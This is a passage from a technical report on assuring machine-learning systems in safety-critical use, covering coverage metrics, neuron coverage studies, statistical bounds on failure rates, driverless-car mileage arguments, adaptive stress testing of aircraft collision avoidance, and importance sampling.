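where Δv is the speed difference, g the gap and t the reaction time. With a reaction time of half a second, a gap of 20 metres and a difference of 30 km/h require gentle braking of 2.2 m/s². A gap of 10 metres and a difference of 40 km/h require 13.9 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A test of the easy case covers the bin and gives no information about the hard one. Engineers could define the bins by required braking instead, so that each contains tests of similar difficulty.

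Several teams have tried to make the list of scenarios shorter or more complete. Weissensteiner and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to group similar scenarios so that fewer need testing, but Stefani and colleagues argue that the method doesn't account for complex interactions between parameters. Schäfer and Cichon divide the ODD into small parts and represent obstacles as generic volumes. The car then has to avoid anything solid of a given size, so nobody needs to list every object it might meet. This should help more with a fallen sofa than with a cyclist, because predicting how a cyclist will move requires recognizing that it is a cyclist.

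Developers can also generate the scenes they lack. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that the driverless-vehicle company Nuro generated from a written description to fill a gap. Such a scene immediately raises the coverage figure, but as evidence it has the same limits as other synthetic data.

### Hulls, spheres and densities

Some measures treat each test as a point in parameter space instead of using bins. Stefani and colleagues summarise Hirschle and colleagues' comparison of several of these measures.

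One way to measure coverage is to divide the volume of the tests' convex hull by the volume of the ODD. This ratio reaches 100 percent once there is a test at every corner of the ODD, so four tests are enough for a square ODD with two parameters, even if the interior has no tests. Adding tests inside the hull doesn't raise the ratio, so a team can't use it to check whether it has filled the gaps.

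Another option is to draw a sphere around each test and treat everything inside as covered. The measured coverage depends on the radius. In a square ODD with sides of 10 units, 50 circles of radius 0.5 have a combined area equal to 39 percent of the square. With radius 1, the figure rises to 157 percent. It can exceed 100 percent because the sum counts overlaps more than once and may include area outside the square. Spheres also become nearly useless when there are many parameters. In a ten-dimensional ODD with sides of 10, a million spheres of radius 1 fill less than 0.03 percent of the volume, even if none overlap.

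Hirschle and colleagues favour kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump K on each of the n tests and averages them:

density(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Places where the density is low are gaps, so the method shows where to add tests. It also handles many parameters better. The team still has to choose how wide the bumps are and what density is enough. Wide bumps can hide a narrow gap, such as the few seconds before closest approach when the advice changes quickly.

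None of these measures includes the model's outputs, so a density map of the test inputs looks the same whether the network performs well or badly.

### Weighting by exposure or severity

Plain coverage counts every bin equally, although some conditions are more common or far more dangerous than others. A team can instead weight each bin and divide the weight of the tested bins by the total weight of all bins. In this invented example, a team has tested a car in every condition except wet nights.

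| Condition | Share of driving | Severity of a failure | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 1 | Yes |
| Wet day | 20% | 1 | Yes |
| Dry night | 9% | 3 | Yes |
| Wet night | 1% | 10 | No |

Coverage is 75 percent if all conditions count equally, 99 percent if the team weights them by exposure, and 33 percent if it weights them by severity. Weighting them by exposure multiplied by severity gives 92 percent. A company could publish any of the four figures without stating anything false.

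Weighting by exposure shows how much of ordinary use the tests reflect. Cotroneo and colleagues' RELAI method similarly draws software tests according to how often each input occurs in operation. The product of exposure and severity would track risk if the model failed equally often in all conditions. Models usually fail more often in rare conditions, so the product tends to understate the importance of a gap in testing those conditions.

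Stefani and colleagues would allow engineers to drop very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. For collision avoidance, this could remove the encounters the system is meant to handle. An ODD derived from routine flights has the same weakness.

### Coverage inside the network

Tests that cover the inputs may still exercise the network's internal behaviour unevenly. Two scenes that look different to an engineer may produce nearly the same activity in the network, and two that look similar may produce different activity. Software engineers therefore looked for a form of structural coverage that works for neural networks.

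*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons with output above t for some test) / (all neurons)

A set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. The DeepXplore program altered images to activate more neurons and kept the images on which several similarly trained networks disagreed. Disagreement means at least one network is wrong, so the program could find errors without new labels, but it would miss any error that all the networks shared.

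The threshold largely determines measured neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured coverage in eight networks on unaltered test images. The average was 86 percent at a threshold of 0, 23 percent at 0.2, 5 percent at 0.5 and 1 percent at 0.75.

Researchers have since proposed many refinements. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen from 2017 to 2024. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides DNNCov, a tool that calculates several common metrics and writes a report.

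| Measure | What counts as covered | Total |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | One of k sections of the range that a neuron's output had in training | k for each neuron |
| Boundary coverage | An output above or below that range | Two for each neuron |
| Top-k coverage | A neuron that has been among the k most active in its layer | All neurons |
| Sign-sign coverage | A pair of neurons in adjacent layers in which a change in the first one's sign alone has changed the second one's sign | All such pairs |
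| Surprise coverage | One of a set of ranges of "surprise" | The number of ranges |

Sign-sign coverage borrows from modified condition/decision coverage, an aviation software criterion that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) treats sign-sign coverage as the most advanced structural measure at the time.

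Finer coverage measures have a very large number of targets. One network that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested has 563,210 neurons, so k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron has about 563 million targets. Nobody knows which of them realistic images could reach.

Surprise adequacy measures how far a test input is from the training data in the network's internal representation. One version compares neuron outputs. It takes the distance from the test input to the nearest training example of the predicted class, then divides it by the distance from that example to its nearest neighbour in another class. Distances of 2 and 8 give a surprise of 0.25, while distances of 12 and 8 give 1.5. A value above 1 means the test input is further from the training example than that example is from another class. Surprise coverage divides the scale into ranges and counts how many contain at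 least one test input.

A hospital can use high surprise values to find records worth reviewing, such as scans from an unfamiliar machine. But if the network relies on a shortcut, a new patient whose record contains that shortcut may get a low surprise value even though the network's answer is wrong.

### Whether neuron coverage predicts failures

Early supporters of coverage measures pointed out that adversarial examples tended to raise coverage and that coverage-guided programs found many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples throughout the space that these measures divide up, so a program that searches for them will find them whether or not it raises coverage. In the same year, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*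 reported the result stated in its title.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether neuron coverage is related to how often images fool a network. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard attacks, adding a term to each attack that pushed the neurons in a layer towards equal activity and so raised neuron coverage. By varying the strength of this term, they produced 2,095 test sets for six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, one for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold.

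Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive correlations came from one digit classifier under one attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the same classifier and attack gave a correlation of −0.67. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, as 44 of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness were negative.

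The experiment is better evidence against maximising neuron coverage than against measuring it. The added coverage term competed with the goal of causing errors, and as its weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65 to 35 percent. The "defects" were also all adversarial, and errors on ordinary images might behave differently. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation but do not consider the measure useless, and they warn against using it as a goal for generating tests.

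One response was NLC, a new measure that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It drops the threshold and uses the variances and covariances of neuron outputs in each layer. NLC met eight design requirements they had set and performed well in their experiments.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower its score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues had tried to fix this by updating the score only when it rises, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has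 no maximum, so a team cannot tell when it has tested enough. Kim had earlier led the work on surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

Kim and colleagues also object to how both critics and supporters of coverage have tested it, arguing that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug usually runs less of the code than a large set of tests that all pass. A set of only adversarial images might likewise find many errors but leave normal conditions untested. They recommend comparing coverage measures on networks with many kinds of known faults, including mistakes that developers really make, but no comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet.

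This is a fair objection to using adversarial success as the only measure, but it gives a safety team no positive evidence to cite for neuron coverage. Until someone shows that neuron coverage predicts faults of some kind, a higher figure gives little reason for confidence.

Newer work on language models fits this reading. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the measures mostly detected that an input was new. They were better at detecting variety, as coverage tracked the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and their balance across categories in 30 of 33.

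A team could use neuron coverage to notice when 1,000 new tests repeat what earlier tests did. Measuring it requires access to the network's internals, which a hospital that buys a closed model won't have. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) notes that such measures are also burdensome when developers retrain often, and recommends pairing them with measures that don't depend on the network's structure.

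### What a coverage report should state

A percentage on its own is almost impossible to review. A useful coverage report gives:

- the parameters, their ranges and their bins, with the reason for each bin size
- every group of combinations that the team removed, the assumption behind the removal, and the coverage before and after it
- the uncovered combinations, and whether the team will test them or exclude them from the ODD
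- the number of tests in each covered combination, the number that the model passed, and how testers knew the right answer
- any weights, and the unweighted figure beside the weighted one
- for measures inside the network, the layers and thresholds
- the exact version of the model, because retraining leaves input coverage unchanged but can change every result.

The number of passes matters because a bin counts as covered after a single test, even if the model fails it. Stefani and colleagues cite a model of software testing by Jeffrey Voas that explains why even a pass is weak evidence. A test reveals a fault only if the program runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a bin meets only the first condition. If a network gives wrong advice in 5 percent of the situations within a bin, one randomly chosen test has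 a 95 percent chance of missing the problem.

Testing a network at every point of a grid doesn't ensure that it is correct. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) tested nine vertical collision-avoidance networks, each on all 4,053,465 points of its input grid. On average, the networks agreed with the original table at 97.77 percent of points, leaving an average of about 90,000 errors per network. The paper calls this agreement rate "neural network coverage", so readers need to check which meaning of "coverage" a report uses.

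Christensen and colleagues found the errors because the table gave the right answer at every grid point, and they stored the corrections in a second, smaller table. Their guarantee applies at the grid points. Between grid points, the system uses the nearest one. The grid stops at 6,000 feet per minute, while the aviation standard goes up to 10,000. For a hospital model or a driverless car, testers have to establish the right answer for each test separately, and a test without a known answer raises coverage but gives no evidence that the model is correct.

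## How many tests are needed to support a failure rate

A team that has tested every condition once still doesn't know how often its model fails. To support a claimed failure rate, it needs many tests with known answers, and lower rates require more tests.

### Tests without a failure

If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask for 95 percent confidence, which means running enough tests that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

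n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a rate of one in 10,000, n is 29,956.

The 95 percent confidence level means that a system with a failure rate worse than the target has less than a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the system is good, which also depends on what the team knew beforehand. The test can also reject good systems. A model that fails once in 100,000 cases, a tenth of the target rate, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 29,956 tests.

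Only cases in which the failure could happen count towards n. To support a claim that a hospital model misses at most 1 percent of sepsis cases, a team needs 299 patients with sepsis and no misses. On a ward where 2 percent of patients develop sepsis, that means following about 15,000 patients.

The hypothetical car from an earlier section is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 20,000 if it has a good independent monitor. Supporting that rate takes about 60,000 encounters. If a pedestrian enters each car's path once every ten hours, 100 cars would have to drive day and night for about eight months. Without the monitor, the target is one in 2 million, and 100 cars would need 68 years.

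### What one failure costs

When some tests fail, the tester adds up the chances of seeing that many failures or fewer. For k failures, n has to be large enough that

Σ [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

For a claimed rate of one in 10,000, this gives:

| Failures seen | Tests needed | Failure rate in the tests, as a share of the claimed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 0% |
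| 1 | about 47,400 | 21% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 32% |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 48% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 59% |

Allowing one failure therefore adds about 17,500 tests. The team has to decide how many failures to allow before it starts testing. If it plans for none, sees one and then extends the run to 47,400 tests, it gives a bad system two chances to pass. A system that fails exactly once in 10,000 cases would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

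These figures also assume that the team does not change the system after a failure. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new system, and the fix may have introduced a worse fault. Without other evidence that the fix is sound, the test count restarts at zero.

### Independent tests and unchanged conditions

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 29,956 frames in under 17 minutes, but the frames are not all independent tests. If each pedestrian appears in 20 frames and the detector gives the same result in all of them, the recording contains only about 1,500 independent tests. With no misses, it supports a miss rate of at most about one in 500. Tests that share a street, a day's weather or a hospital scanner can also be dependent, so the team should count the largest group of tests that tend to fail together as one test.

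The tests must also be representative of use. If a detector passes all 29,956 tests but only about 300 of them took place on rainy nights, the tests support only the claim that its miss rate on those nights is below about 1 percent. In a city where rainy nights make up 20 percent of cases, the detector's overall miss rate could be one in 500, which is 20 times the rate the team thought it had established.

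### Bounds based on the size of the model

EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model can do in operation than it did in development. One kind depends on the complexity of the model, measured by its VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs that some model of the same design could label in every possible way. With n training examples and a permitted chance δ that the bound is wrong, EASA prints the bound as

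gap < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

If d and n are both one million and δ is 0.05, the gap is 0.83. A model that made no errors in training could still be wrong 83 percent of the time, so the bound is useless for safety. The bound is loose because it must hold for every model the design could produce, including one that memorised its training data. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 120 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it leaves open the possibility of tighter ones.

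A separate test set avoids the problem. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the error rate on n test cases and the true error rate to

gap ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the gap is about 0.014, whatever the size of the network. If the developers used the same test set to pick the best of 100 versions, the gap would rise to about 0.020. Both kinds of bound assume that the test cases are independent and that conditions in use match those in the data.

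Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to rare failures because it allows for failure rates near 50 percent, where chance variation is largest. Limiting the gap between the observed and true failure rates to one in 10,000 would take 184 million test cases with this method. If no test fails, 29,956 tests are enough to support a failure rate below one in 10,000.

### The miles needed to match human drivers

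Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Treating each mile as one test, they found that

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death would show, with 95 percent confidence, that driverless cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

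Measuring the rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. The human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the fleet's rate is lower.

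In 2016 these distances looked impractical, since Google's whole fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project later became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In March, Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so its total probably passed 275 million early in July.

### Why passing 275 million miles does not settle the question

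The RAND figure applies to miles without a death, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, 271.3 million miles support a rate of 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is well above the benchmark, compared with 1.10 if there had been no deaths.

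Deciding which crashes to count is sometimes harder than this. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports a July 2026 crash in which, according to Waymo, another car hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and then struck the Waymo. Waymo's method counts the worst injury in the whole sequence, even if it happened before the Waymo was hit.

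The software has also changed many times over those miles. The RAND calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Lorenzo Strigini puts it in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires testing on the same software version to support a reliability claim. Waymo pools the miles from its releases because each release has too few on its own. The pooled result therefore reflects the average performance of many versions, and the current version could be better or worse than that average.

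The benchmark of 1.09 also covers different driving conditions from Waymo's. It includes every kind of US road, in all weather, and all vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Waymo drives mainly on surface streets in five urban areas with little snow. The company advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much by place. Human drivers in its San Francisco benchmark have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

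The unit used to measure the failure rate also matters. RAND counted deaths per mile, whereas Waymo counts how often a vehicle is involved in a crash. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting vehicles gives a higher rate than counting each crash once. If the right benchmark for Waymo's streets were half of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 550 million miles without a death. Waymo states that it has not driven enough to test its effect on fatalities, and it does not report fatalities separately.

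The record is much stronger for less severe crashes. Waymo compares itself with human drivers in the same areas and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If crashes are independent and the benchmark is right, this count implies with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most about 13 percent of the human rate.

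That count may be slightly low, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Doubling the count to 6 would still leave the upper limit near 20 percent, so chance is not a serious objection. Errors in the benchmark are a stronger objection. For example, Waymo could not adjust the benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. But it also made no allowance for serious human crashes that never reach police records, which probably makes its own cars look worse by comparison. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data. A later section covers an independent city-by-city study that provides another check.

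### Failure rates too low to test

Target failure rates for aircraft are much lower. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Two papers from 1993 argued that cleverer testing could not make this practical.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

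Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs and extend it into the future. A flight control system that takes 10 inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours, so keeping the probability of failure over that time to 10⁻⁹ allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which one program's failure probability had fallen to 0.0008 per input. By that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Real debugging also slows down because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error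 only once in some 5,000 years of running.

Running several separately written programs and letting them vote does not solve the problem either. The low combined failure rate depends on the programs failing independently, and showing that they do at such low rates would take as much testing as before. Littlewood and Strigini add that separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, much as fog impaired both the invented car's camera model and its monitor.

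Butler and Finelli found one exception: a system that needs an answer rarely but can be tested quickly. If the system takes one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, testing is expected to take 1.3 years. The collision-avoidance network can also be tested much faster than real time, because its original table supplies the right answers. At a million tests a second, 3 billion simulated situations would take 50 minutes. Engineers would still have to convert the resulting rate per situation into a rate per flight hour. The result would hold only if the simulated situations matched real ones in variety and frequency, and it would show only that the network agrees with the table.

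Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new data. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer starts with no knowledge of its failure rate, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another t₀ hours is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it survives another billion is about one in a million. To conclude that the system has an even chance of surviving another billion hours, an observer must either see a billion hours without a failure or start with a very strong belief that the system is reliable.

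They doubted that anyone could justify such beliefs. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten successful systems in ten attempts. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the chance that the eleventh succeeds is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 percent, which is well short of near-certainty. Proofs apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they thought it doesn't help enough.

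A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour seems a reasonable target, since it leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini did not dismiss such targets as meaningless, and they accepted that extremely reliable software exists, because long use of many copies has shown it. Their argument is about what anyone can know before that use. It has influenced later practice, and according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

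### Adding evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to let an assessor count earlier evidence without exaggerating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those probabilities. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) requires only a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on any real car's failure rate. The method then uses the prior that fits both statements and gives the least support to the claimed failure rate.

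For a claim that the failure rate is at most p, after n miles without a failure, the worst case has only two possibilities. With probability θ the rate is exactly ε, the highest value that still meets the goal. Otherwise it is just above p, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable rate. The resulting confidence is

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

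Zhao and colleagues set p to RAND's human fatality rate and ε to a goal 100 times lower. They calculated how many miles without a death an assessor needs to become 95 percent confident that the car is as safe as a human driver. The number depends on how confident the assessor already is that the car meets the goal: 476 million miles at 10 percent, about 273 million at 50 percent, 69 million at 90 percent and none at 95 percent. The figure for 50 percent is almost the same as RAND's, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things.

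The result is therefore only as good as the reasons for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simple safety systems without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability people want from driverless cars.

With 90 percent prior confidence and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, one death raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² lowers the requirement to about 920 million miles. An assessor would struggle to defend either floor, yet the choice between them changes the requirement by more than 600 million miles.

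The calculation is conservative only in its choice of prior. It still treats miles as independent and assumes a constant failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the first assumption by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous test failed. The records can also be too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that even deliberately cautious use of logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions when the logs record that a safety monitor made an error but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

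Some test evidence can remain useful after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city, with the same software. In its numerical example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is at least as safe in the new season, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less. The paper bases the 90 percent on a drop in the share of adverse scenarios from 14 to 9 percent, which is a reason to expect the car to be at least as safe but doesn't establish that exact figure. A company that moved its cars from Phoenix to a snowy city would have little basis for such confidence.

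## Finding failures by simulation and ruling them out by proof

A simulator runs faster than real time and lets a team stage dangerous events without hurting anyone. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Teams use these tools to find failures so they can fix them, estimate how often failures happen, or prove that a certain kind of failure cannot happen.

Evidence gathered for one of these aims is poor evidence for the others. If a program that searches for collisions finds one in 18 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean 18 percent of real encounters end in a collision. If it finds none, collisions may still be possible.

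### Searching for the likeliest failure

A basic search treats the simulator as a function. Its inputs are conditions the tester controls, such as the wind or a pedestrian's walking speed, and its output measures how close the run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. An optimisation program keeps changing the inputs to reduce that distance until it produces a collision.

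Such a search often succeeds in useless ways. It can make an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Adaptive stress testing looks instead for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the goal as

max over x₀, x₁, … of Π p(xₜ | sₜ), where the run must end in failure

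Here sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t, xₜ is a disturbance such as a pilot's turn, and p is a model of how likely that disturbance is.

The search uses reinforcement learning. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance and receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ), so the sum of the rewards is highest for the most likely sequence. At the end, it receives a bonus if there was a failure, or otherwise a penalty equal to the distance between the aircraft when they missed each other. The penalty guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss of 200 feet scores better than a miss of 2,000 feet.

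Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system, while US regulators were still developing it. They drew starting positions from a statistical model of American air traffic and used the search to choose how the simulated pilots flew. The pilots always obeyed the system's instructions to climb or descend, after a delay of three to five seconds. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

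The search found a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting points. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued an instruction but before the pilots began to follow it, so a pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft. Random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions, so the study does not report how many times faster the search was.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting points. In some, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and then the same instruction, so they never separated. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, which is a good sign that the search finds real problems.

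The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS, the older system it replaces, in parallel and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting points, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. A developer could use this kind of comparison to look for new faults in a retrained model.

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) extended the approach in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, finding more failures than their baseline methods did, and ones more likely to occur. For driverless cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than the tree search used for ACAS X, and that these failures were more likely to occur.

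A search that finds no failures doesn't show that none exist. When a search does find failures, their estimated likelihoods depend on the simulator. Lee and colleagues left out the early traffic alerts that warn real pilots before the first instruction, so they considered some of the sudden manoeuvres they found even rarer than their model implied. The likelihoods are also probability densities, which can rank failures but don't give a failure rate.

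### Estimating how often failures happen

To estimate a rate, a team can draw conditions at their natural frequencies, run the simulator many times and count the failures. If each of N independent runs fails with probability p, the relative standard error of the estimate is

√((1 − p) / (Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

For a relative error of 10 percent, the team needs to see about 100 failures (Np ≈ 100). If one run in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs. (About 3 million runs without a failure would support an upper limit of one in a million, but they would not measure the rate.) With 1,000 processors and one second per run, 100 million runs take about 28 hours. If one run in a billion fails, the same precision takes more than three years.

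Aviation researchers have run simulations on this scale. Lee and colleagues reproduce results for the two collision-avoidance systems on three sets of simulated encounters.

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near-collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | Near-collisions per 10,000 with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

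If the encounters in the largest set are independent and count equally, chance would change its ACAS X rate by less than 1 percent. But the rate differs about a hundredfold between sets because they contain different encounters. ACAS X did better than TCAS in all three sets, so the comparison between the systems is much more trustworthy than any of the absolute rates.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose conditions x occur with probability p(x) in reality and the team draws them with probability q(x) instead. The estimated failure rate is

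(1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run.

In an invented example, a car crashes whenever the road is icy and the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Each condition has a probability of one in 1,000 and they are independent, so the true crash rate is one in a million. The team simulates each condition half the time. A run with both then has a weight of

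(0.001 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.000004

About 250 of 1,000 runs have both conditions and end in a crash. The estimate is 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is the correct value. A relative error of 10 percent now takes about 300 runs instead of 100 million.

A poor choice of q can give an answer that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose the car also hits pedestrians who step out from behind parked lorries, which happens in two runs per million, and the team left that frequency unchanged in q. The true crash rate is then three in a million. There is a 99.8 percent chance that no such pedestrian appears in 1,000 runs, in which case the team reports about one in a million with an apparent error of under 6 percent. If a pedestrian does appear, it will most likely be in a run that lacks ice, hard braking or both, which makes the estimate far too high. A crash with neither has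 a weight of about 4, which alone raises the estimate to 0.004, more than 1,000 times the true rate.

The formula is unbiased only if q can produce every condition that occurs in reality, as *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes. A team that simulated only icy roads would never see crashes on dry ones, no matter how many simulations it ran. A common remedy, described in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), is to build q as a mixture with one component for each region of dangerous conditions. Adaptive stress testing can help locate those regions.

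The team can also repeat the estimate with a different q and check whether a few runs with large weights make up most of the total. Neither check reliably reveals a cause of failure that is missing from every run. In the example, the estimate looks excellent because all 250 crashes have the same tiny weight.

### Checking the simulator

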